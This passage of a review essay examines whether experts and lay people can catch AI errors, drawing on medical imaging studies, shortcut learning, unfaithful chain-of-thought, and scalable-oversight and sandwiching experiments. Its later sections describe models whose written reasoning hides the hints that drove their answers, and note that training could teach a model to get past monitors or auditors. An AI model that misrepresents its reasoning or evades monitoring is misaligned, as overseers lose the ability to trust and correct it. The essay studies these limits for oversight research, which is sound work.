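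A small difference in skill could therefore produce the whole gap between students and physicians. If students who ignored the AI were right 8.4% of the time instead of 11.5%, about 80% of them would count as deferential, 6.7 points more than among the physicians. The analysis adjusted for years of experience and self-rated knowledge but not for how well people did on their own.

The same problem also affects the study's conclusion that the people most in need of help are the most easily misled. Deferential physicians started out 19.4 points less accurate than the others, but sorting people by whether they got any difficult cases right will always put more of the weaker ones in the group that got none. Among lay people, the deferential group also started out less accurate (65.8% compared with 72.5%). The definition is less of a problem there, because a lay reader who was right 70% of the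 time and ignored the AI would have only a 9% chance of getting both wrongly labelled moles wrong.

Columbia DBMI goes further, stating that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the tables don't show a steady trend. Among students and physicians together, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but those with 5 to 10 years, or with more than 20, did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. Among physicians alone, no experience bracket differed significantly.

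A short test of whether people question their first thought was a better predictor. In one of its three puzzles, people had to work out how many days a patch of mould needs to cover half a loaf if it doubles every day and covers the whole loaf in 40 days. The tempting answer is 20, but the right one is 39. Each extra correct answer went with a drop of 4.4 percentage points in the share of deferential people, so the lowest and highest scorers differed by about 13 points, twice the difference between students and physicians. The flawed definition affects this result too, but the result fits the idea that catching an error depends on a habit of checking as well as on knowledge.

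The conclusions that hold up are fairly modest. Lay people made many errors by following the AI, and written explanations probably made them more willing to follow it. Students relied on the AI more than physicians did on an identical task, which is some evidence that training makes people more independent. But the study does not show that training made physicians better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Radiology provides better evidence on that point.

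Earlier work on skin diagnosis gives little reason to think that expertise protects against faulty AI. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues found in 2020 that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. The least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI. Xu and colleagues cite this paper first as research in which medical experience made minimal difference, and later as support for their finding that experts make better use of AI.

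Groh and colleagues (2024) compared specialists with generalists in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Working from photographs alone, dermatologists named the right disease 38% of the time and primary care physicians 19%. The specialists were twice as accurate but still missed most of the diagnoses. Xu and colleagues also report that when the AI in that experiment was right only 47% of the time, the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin widened. They suggest that physicians may adopt more of the AI's errors in difficult cases as its accuracy falls, which is in tension with their conclusion that physicians are resilient.

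### Answering before or after the AI

Half the participants in each group answered on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The other half saw the suggestion with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. Both halves made two decisions per image, so the extra thought from a second decision shouldn't alone explain any difference between them.

Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI first hurt both lay people and physicians when the AI was wrong. The proportion of deferential lay people was on average 8.4 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI first. The proportion was higher in all four formats, but the difference was not significant in any of them after adjustment. When all 623 people are pooled, the unadjusted difference is about two standard errors, so the order probably had some effect.

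Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference". But each of the two groups compared had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points is three or four people. After adjustment, the difference fell to 12.1 points and was not significant (p = 0.150). Physicians who saw only a label showed no difference. Random assignment makes it less likely that skill alone produced the result, but with groups this small, one could easily have ended up with a few more of the capable doctors.

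The order made no detectable difference to the final accuracy of either lay people or physicians. This is compatible with the order affecting how much they deferred to the AI, because when an AI is right about 80% of the time, the gains and losses from following it more can cancel out.

Hiding the AI's suggestion and asking people to look again also had little effect on accuracy, which changed by 0.2 points among lay people and 2.3 points among physicians. Neither change was significant. An organisation that wants an auditor's independent opinion would therefore have to get it before the auditor sees the model's answer, because the answer's influence is hard to undo.

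### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

All the explanations in that study were generated after the classifier had chosen a label. A different group of researchers built a model around the features dermatologists already use and tested it in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their main objection to ordinary heat maps was that a dermatologist who finds a genuine sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will tend to assume the model used it. An auditor's knowledge can therefore be a disadvantage, because the auditor may attribute the model's output to a good reason that played no part in it.

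To avoid this, 14 dermatologists marked the relevant features on 3,611 images of moles and melanomas, choosing from a fixed list that included grey patterns and thick branched lines. The model learned to detect these features and labelled a mole as melanoma if it found at least two signs of melanoma. Clinicians saw each feature's name and an outline of its location. Unlike GPT-4V's rationales, these explanations named features that had determined the label, though the model could still detect a feature that wasn't there.

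The 116 clinicians in the experiment became more confident and trusting but not significantly more accurate:

| | No AI | AI label | Label with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with wrong labels more often when they saw explanations. This increase was not significant, but there was no sign that explanations helped them catch the model's errors. Without explanations, they caught only 37% of those errors.

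The model labelled 81% of the images in its test set correctly. If the clinicians saw a similar share of correct labels, they would have rejected about 20% of the correct ones before seeing explanations and 18% afterwards, which gives a d' of roughly 0.5 both times. Explanations in the experts' own vocabulary seem to have made clinicians slightly more willing to agree with the model, but no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

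One reason may be that clinicians don't agree on the features either. Two clinicians looking at the same mole chose features with an average overlap of only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the overlap between a clinician and the AI (0.27). If qualified colleagues usually give different reasons, an unfamiliar reason from the AI is only weak evidence that something is wrong.

Clinicians trusted the AI somewhat more when its reasons matched their own, at least when both diagnosed melanoma (a correlation of 0.23). This is reasonable, but it would also make them less suspicious of a model that missed the same things they did.

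Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, which is examining skin with a special magnifier, tended to gain slightly more accuracy from the explanations (correlation 0.2, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.37). Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the label alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations appeared. Perhaps people need to know the features well before a list of them is useful.

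A second experiment gave that idea less support. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each and tracked their eye movements. They found no relationship between experience and how much the explanations helped (a correlation of −0.08). They point out that they measured experience in years as a dermatologist, while the first experiment asked how regularly people used dermoscopy and whether they took part in research on it. Regular practice with the features may matter more than time in the profession, but one weak positive result and one null result are too little evidence to tell.

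This time, explanations improved accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Chanda and colleagues showed only the feature the model was most confident about, instead of every feature it had detected, and asked the dermatologists only for a diagnosis. Either change could have made the explanations easier to use. But the gain is small, less than half an image per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 dermatologists became less accurate. The explanations also always came in the second round, after the dermatologists had diagnosed the same images with the AI's label, so seeing the images again could account for some of the improvement.

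In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI. When they saw only its label, their gaze settled on about 20 points if they disagreed and 14 if they agreed. The counts were 23 and 17 when they also saw explanations. Explanations made no significant difference to how much they looked when the AI was wrong. Physicians in the chest X-ray experiment spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice. That is compatible with the skin result, because a reader who accepts a wrong label has no disagreement to investigate.

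### When the model is better than the reader

In the first of these melanoma experiments, the model was more accurate than the clinicians who checked it, whether or not they had its help. When the model gave only a label, the clinicians overruled it for about 23 of every 100 images, and by the estimate above they were right in only about 7 of those cases. They would have scored higher by accepting every label, but they would then have caught none of the model's errors.

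A model's advantage can disappear when the images change. The improved version in the second experiment reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the researchers' own test set, but only 76.9% on an external set. The dermatologists averaged 82.7% with its help. These figures suggest that a specialist could be less accurate than the model on one set of images and more accurate on another, although the comparison is indirect because each dermatologist saw only 16 images.

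Xu and colleagues compared which photographs were difficult for people and for AI. The AI tended to do better when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when the symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. The comparison rests on illustrative examples, not a systematic count, but these suggest that a human auditor has a reasonable chance of catching an error when the model has misread something odd that a person can see in the photograph.

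## Right answers reached for the wrong reasons

An auditor who checks diagnoses one at a time has no reason to object to correct ones. A model that relies on a shortcut can keep giving correct diagnoses as long as the shortcut and the disease occur together, so the auditor sees nothing wrong until the data include cases where one occurs without the other.

People also tend to examine reasons less closely when they accept the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers on 400 moral scenarios with pictures and found that they often overlooked flawed reasoning when they agreed with the model's verdict. Moral verdicts can't be checked against an answer key, but a doctor who has reached the same diagnosis as the model may well overlook flaws in its reasoning too.

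### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, and at the National Institutes of Health, 1.2% were. On new X-rays from the same two places, the network had an AUC of 0.931. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On X-rays from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data, the AUC was 0.815.

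Much of the higher score came from telling the two institutions apart. More than 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, so a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scored 0.861 without using anything in the image. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each institution's X-rays separately, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as networks trained on a single institution.

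They then built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from:

| Share of training X-rays with pneumonia | AUC at the same two institutions | AUC at Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

An auditor who compared these two networks on X-rays from the original institutions would choose the second, even though it did worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance.

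Another network, trained only to identify which institution an X-ray came from, was right more than 99.9% of the time for both institutions. Its heat maps often highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Those maps show that the token can identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Covering the corner would not have removed the shortcut, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

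A radiologist knows that a metal token has nothing to do with pneumonia and would object to a heat map that highlighted it. But knowing what pneumonia looks like doesn't help anyone discover that two hospitals process their images slightly differently. For that, the auditor needs to know what data the model was trained on, how its output changes when the input changes, and what it computes along the way. Even with full access, Zech and colleagues discovered only by going through the images that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with the colours inverted. A network had already learned to separate these X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

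### Planted shortcuts

To measure how often auditors miss a shortcut, researchers need to know that it is there. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted their own in hand X-rays grouped by stage of growth, knee X-rays grouped by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one version of the hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they used a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background instead.

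They then checked that the resulting models used the artefacts. They took artefact-free images that the model had put in another class, added the artefact, and counted how often the model switched to the class associated with it. A model counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artefact and every class.

The researchers used three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concept scores and training-image rankings. They made the heat maps with four methods. The concept scores measured how strongly a class depended on a feature, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, that the auditor had chosen and illustrated with example images. The rankings listed the training images that had most influenced an answer.

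An auditor who knew about the tag could usually confirm that the model used it. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty model's heat maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. Concept scores also revealed the model's use of the tag when the auditor tested for it, and a tagged X-ray brought up more tagged training images.

The blur was much harder to find. Similarity to the ideal map dropped to between 0.13 and 0.21, and concept scores missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. A reader can see and name a tag, but someone looking at a highlighted background would still have to work out that its sharpness mattered.

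Adebayo and colleagues assumed that an auditor who didn't know which artefact to look for would see only images without it. They compared the explanations from faulty and sound models for such images, and concluded that the differences would not alert anyone. The concept scores support this, because a statistical test found no significant difference between the two models' scores. The support from the heat maps is less clear. For the tag, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 between faulty and sound models, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. So the maps did differ, but an auditor normally has no sound version of the model to compare with.

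The assumption also seems pessimistic for something as visible as a tag. Anyone browsing heat maps for ordinary X-rays in the affected class would soon see a highlighted tag and might wonder about it, though they would not discover the blur this way. The highlighted tag could also mislead them, because heat maps of sound models tended to highlight it too (0.46 to 0.61 similarity with the ideal map).

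The team also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they would be to recommend using it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
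| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Among unwarned people, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 but left the sound model's at 4, so these people had apparently noticed something. Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations were ineffective for everyone else is therefore a little too strong, though a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from installing the model. The medians are also noisy. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

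### Information that people don't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain the evidence even if people can't find it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell faulty models from sound ones using explanations from the remaining 60. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

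The classifier identified faulty models from their heat maps 98.7% to 100% of the time on one set of computer-generated shapes, and 72% to 83% of the time on a second set. On the first set, it did almost as well when the image contained no artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to the artefact, although people see nothing unusual in those heat maps.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the measures Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy example, heat maps made of random noise scored 0.965 for finding a known artefact, while perfect maps scored 1.000. The similarity figures may therefore be a poor guide to how much a heat map reveals.

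The reply is convincing about the information but much less convincing about unknown shortcuts. The classifier was trained on 140 labelled models, and every faulty one used the same artefact as the faulty models in the test. An auditor looking for a shortcut that nobody has thought of has no such examples to learn from. The images were also far simpler than X-rays. Still, the result matters for the first of the four steps from flaw to rejection, because whether a flaw is visible in an explanation depends on who or what reads it.

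### Letting dermatologists name what changed

A heat map is especially unhelpful for skin, where colour, texture and pattern overlap. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used altered images to audit five skin cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained an image generator to turn a photograph of a mole into two near-copies, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. They designed the training so that the generator would change only features that affected the classifier's output.

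Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these pairs, working independently and blind. They said which image looked more like a melanoma and described in their own words how the two differed. The most common difference was how dark the mole was. Some of the other features had little to do with the mole:

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker mole | Usually more malignant | Doctors use this sign too |
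| Blue-white veil over the mole | More malignant, mainly for one classifier | A specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Differed between classifiers | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually more benign in magnified images | Probably irrelevant, though it may hint at the place on the body |
| Pinker image | Differed between classifiers | Almost certainly an effect of lighting or camera settings |

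The middle column came from the method, since the two doctors could not have known from dermatology alone that a pinker photograph would change a classifier's answer. The last column came from medical knowledge, which the image generator lacked. Naming the features took both the method and medical knowledge, because the generator made the differences visible and the dermatologists knew what to call them. Presumably a lay person could have spotted the pinkness but would have struggled to identify the blue-white veil. DeGrave and colleagues included no lay readers, so we don't know how much of the list needed an expert.

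Once the doctors had named a feature, the researchers could sometimes test it without them. They changed the colour balance of 20,260 images and measured the classifiers' outputs. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's outputs toward benign and another's toward malignant, as expected from the pairs. The researchers had no reliable way to add or remove most of the other features in isolation, so those findings depend more on the generator and the two dermatologists.

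DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have hidden patterns specific to the AI. A change too subtle for a dermatologist to notice can still have a large effect on the output, but it would not appear on the list. The dermatologists' opinions of which image looked more malignant are also a poor guide to which classifier to trust, because those opinions agreed most with one of the smartphone apps, although other classifiers were more accurate.

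Explaining why a model uses a feature is another problem. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), senior author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a classifier's training data might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. This is reasonable, but in the magnified images hair usually pushed the classifiers towards "benign". An expert can easily think of a plausible cause, but the developers would have to check the training data to test it.

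Medical knowledge is most useful for deciding whether a feature is a shortcut. Zech and colleagues describe how a model for detecting a collapsed lung might learn to look for the chest tube used to treat it. Such a model could do well at every hospital, so testing it on outside data would not reveal the problem. A doctor would see at once that it may miss untreated patients, who are the ones that need the diagnosis.

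Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, found that recent chest X-ray models still take shortcuts of this kind, using one disease as a proxy for another. They edited X-rays of healthy chests to add a single disease, and radiologists checked samples of the edits. Every existing model they tested also raised its estimates for diseases they had not added. In one of the newest models, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

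Some of that rise may have been correct. The radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show each of the other diseases. Judging which links are mistakes also takes a doctor. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model partly on edited images, which removed most of the shortcuts, but the model still tended to predict an enlarged heart when they added fluid in the lungs. They considered this reasonable because heart trouble is the usual cause of such fluid.

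### Written reasons that did not produce the answer

A model can also reach a right answer for reasons other than the ones it writes down. Some of these cases are easy for an expert to catch. MedTech Dive reported on a study in which GPT-4V misread the medical image but still reached the right answer 27% of the time. A doctor who compared the rationale with the image could see the mistake.

A rationale is harder to audit when every statement in it is true. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, to be a faithful explanation. The steps must make a difference to the result, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every important cause, and the steps must be valid. An expert in the subject can judge only whether the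 steps are valid, because the other three conditions concern what happened inside the model, which even perfect knowledge of medicine doesn't reveal.

An auditor's domain knowledge can expose some false accounts of a model's reasoning but not others. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit. A mathematician who redid the calculation could catch the invented value. In another example, a model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Knowing arithmetic would not help an auditor catch this mismatch, because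 both the described method and the answer were correct.

Hints matter in practice because users often include their own opinion in a question. A doctor might mention a suspected diagnosis, and the model might adopt it and write a sound case for it. The rationale will look fine whenever the doctor is right. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint that had influenced it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39% (both are 2025 models).

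Which text the auditor reads also matters. Many models produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when the thinking text of open-weight models acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint, the visible answer left it out 55.4% of the time. Reading both texts is therefore much better than reading only the answer, but in 11.8% of cases neither text mentioned the hint's influence.

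Automated detectors are not a dependable substitute for an auditor's domain knowledge. In an example from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a hint changed a model's answer, but the written reasoning showed no sign of it. Detectors based on simple metrics mostly picked up whether the answer was correct. A language model used as a judge did better overall, but its performance dropped on cases where the answer was wrong.

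Researchers often rely on a model's chain of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

### Picking the step that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how a model uses its own reasoning text. They took 30 texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving primary-school arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time, had the model continue from the shortened text, and noted whether a chosen later sentence changed. If it did, the removed sentence had influenced it.

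Eighty people then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the text up to the chosen sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced it. Participants also saw how the model's continuation began when that sentence was missing.

Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. People with a background in science or engineering scored 28% and the others 30%. Having a master's degree rather than a bachelor's made no significant difference, nor did familiarity with AI reasoning texts or frequent use of AI. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

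Everyone in the experiment had a degree and the problems were easy, so they had the subject knowledge they needed. They could have checked every sum in the text and still not have known which sentences the model depended on.

One of the questions shows why. A man runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The task is to pick the earlier sentence that led the model to write this. The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint is the more obvious choice. The model could still find the distance in the original problem when the sentence about length was missing, but without the "Hmm" sentence it went on to something else.

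That example also suggests that the test is rather hard on the participants. They had to predict what would change the model's next sentence, but that change may not affect its final answer. An auditor cares more about what the answer depends on, and someone who chose the sentence containing the distance had understood the arithmetic. Barez and colleagues point out another difficulty with deletion tests in general: the shortened text may be unlike anything the model would write, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

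People also scored very differently on the two models' texts, getting 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. Readers of the Qwen-3 texts may have followed a story that led them away from the right sentence. DeepSeek-R1's texts were at least partly readable in this sense, although Levy and colleagues call the failure universal. Participants' experience with AI made no difference, but the comparison was between ordinary users, so it doesn't show how well people who study these models for a living would do.

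### What reading the reasoning can still catch

The best argument for reading a model's reasoning is that the model sometimes has to write it down. If a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model needs the written steps to reach its answer and can't easily leave them out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this idea on eleven models and found support for it. On this view, the hint experiments exaggerate the danger, because a model can copy a simple hint without any written work. If it has to decode a complicated hint first, it will tend to do so in the text.

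The models had no instruction to hide anything and seemed to write the decoding out by choice, so the paper cautions that this habit might not survive training that rewards a model for getting past a monitor. It also notes that the result assumes the model doesn't write in a hidden code, and that some models may have ignored the harder clues, which would look the same as being unable to decode them silently.

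A reader may also be able to catch bad behaviour without a faithful account of what caused it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat detection and faithfulness as separate questions and give an example of each without the other. In one experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, although seven different analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In another, on software security flaws, the researchers found internal signals that influenced the models' answers, but a monitor that had both the reasoning and the reference answer did no better than one that always gave the most common verdict.

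People who can't check the answer themselves are probably in a worse position than these monitors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people in this position and found that reasoning texts made them more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also complained that long reasoning texts were tiring to follow.

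Subject knowledge becomes useful again when the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. The eleven-model experiment measured whether a model wrote down its decoding, but didn't test whether a reader would understand it. If a model has to calculate a drug dose in writing, a pharmacist can find a wrong conversion that a reader who doesn't know the units would miss.

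## Auditing models that know more than their auditors

In the medical experiments, somebody always knew the right answer. An internist who couldn't judge advice about a chest X-ray could, at least in principle, have asked a radiologist. But if a model knew more about chest X-rays than any radiologist, the radiologist would have nobody better to ask. If doctors catch errors mainly by comparing the model's reasons with what they already know, the radiologist would be in the same position as the internist. Every auditor is a task non-expert on any subject where the model knows more than any person does.

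The 2021 chest X-ray experiment gives a rough idea of how much an auditor's weaker knowledge matters. Internal and emergency physicians caught fewer errors than radiologists did and objected to more than twice as much good advice. Those physicians still knew a good deal of medicine, so when the gap between auditor and model is much wider, a closer comparison may be the lay people who followed wrong labels on moles, or the least experienced mammography readers.

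This argument by analogy can fail in several places. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could say which two numbers multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. The factory workers who had a picture of a faultless board were in a similar position. Many judgements, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray is a lesion, are not so easy to check. Checking can even be harder than finding an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one themselves.

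A model that knows more than its auditor may still make errors that the auditor knows enough to catch. A model could know more pharmacology than any doctor and still misread the patient's weight, which a nurse might notice. To catch an error, the auditor needs to know about the thing the model got wrong, but doesn't need to know more than the model overall.

Auditors may also have more time than the physicians in the 2024 X-ray experiment, who spent about 20 seconds on each piece of advice. For an important audit, an organisation could give its auditors days to learn what they don't know by reading about the subject, running tests and consulting other people.

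The medical results may be too optimistic in one respect. The wrong advice came either from researchers, who assigned it at random, or from models with ordinary faults. If training rewards a model for getting past its auditors, it will tend to make errors that those auditors can't check.

### Sandwiching

Audits of models that know more than their auditors are hard to test directly, because nobody can grade an audit of an answer that nobody can verify. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a workaround and called it sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model, and the more capable group provides the standard for judging how well they did.

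In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't program supervise a model that writes short functions, and software engineers provide the standard for judging the results. In another, people who are fluent in English or French but barely know the other language supervise a translation between the two. The non-experts represent people who will one day have to supervise a model that knows more than they do. The experts don't help them, because the experiment imitates a situation in which there are no experts.

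One commenter on Cotra's post argued that the main problem is that people can't evaluate outcomes reliably, and that a model trained on their judgements will produce things that look good to them without being good. People may not understand what they want well enough to ask the right questions. Most sandwiching experiments can't test this, because the researchers write the questions and often the possible answers.

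Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Scalable oversight means methods meant to let weaker judges reliably supervise more capable models. Here, the method was simply to let participants chat freely with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions.

Some of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too short to read the story, so they had to rely on the model to find what they needed.

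| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best of 20 written chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score alone. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had hired five for each task but excluded the one who scored far higher than the rest without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because the design needs non-experts. Still, both excluded people did better alone than the others did on average with the model.

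Participants also learned the correct answer after each question. They barely improved as they went along, but this feedback could still have helped them judge when to trust the model. Auditors would not get it for answers that nobody can verify.

The model's help also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. On MMLU their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers. On questions where the group was as certain as the scale allowed, it was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to doubt them.

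On QuALITY, one participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the model for a quotation from the story that contained the answer. Finding a quotation takes seconds, while reading the whole story takes 15 to 30 minutes, so checking is easier than solving here. MMLU had no text to search, so participants asked the model for separate facts before asking for an answer, or reset the conversation and asked it whether each option was true or false, to see whether it contradicted itself.

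### How much of the gain came from auditing

People could have achieved much of this gain without spotting a single flaw in the model's reasoning. A participant who guesses among the four options whenever they don't know the answer to an MMLU question would score 57.2% alone if they knew about 43% of the answers, because guessing would get a quarter of the remaining 57% right and add 14 points. If they instead copied the model on the questions they didn't know, and the model was right 57.2% of the time on those too, they would score 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that participants actually scored.

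The match is partly luck, because the model probably did worse on questions that people found difficult, and people can't always tell which answers they know. The same calculation gives 72.0% for QuALITY, almost five points below the real score, so the quotations may have helped there. If the calculation uses the model's higher scores instead of the scores for its direct answers, the predictions rise to about 80% and 77%, and participants would have done no better than this simple strategy on either task.

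Recchia and colleagues found some evidence for the strategy when they reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues infer that people often answered from their own knowledge and deferred to the model when they were unsure. There was no such pattern on QuALITY.

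This evidence is indirect, because hard questions would produce longer conversations and more mistakes even if nobody followed the strategy. The inference is still reasonable, and it is consistent with the medical results. The participants corrected the model where they had knowledge it lacked.

### Questions on which people knew very little

Recchia and colleagues tested people without that advantage by choosing subjects they were unlikely to know. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. People answered each question alone, discussed it with GPT-3.5, then answered again, which took about seven minutes per question. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

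Recchia and colleagues gave all participants the questioning strategies that seemed to work in the earlier experiment, such as asking for separate facts and looking for contradictions. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answer every time.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) still ended up with the right answer. The overall score of 71% implies that people rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Together, these rates give a d' of about 0.6, slightly better than the 0.4 of the internal and emergency physicians in the X-ray experiment.

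When Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations, they found that the model had switched to arguing for the right answer in 20 of them. In 40, the participant had drawn contradictory statements from the model, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or both. Only one person reported already knowing the answer. So people with almost no knowledge of a subject can catch some errors, in this case about a fifth, by questioning the model skilfully. But this method depends on the model contradicting itself, and Recchia and colleagues doubt that it would work on one whose mistakes were consistent with each other or one that was good at deceiving people.

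Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall score of 73% was not significantly higher than the others' 69%. Offering a bonus payment made no significant difference either.

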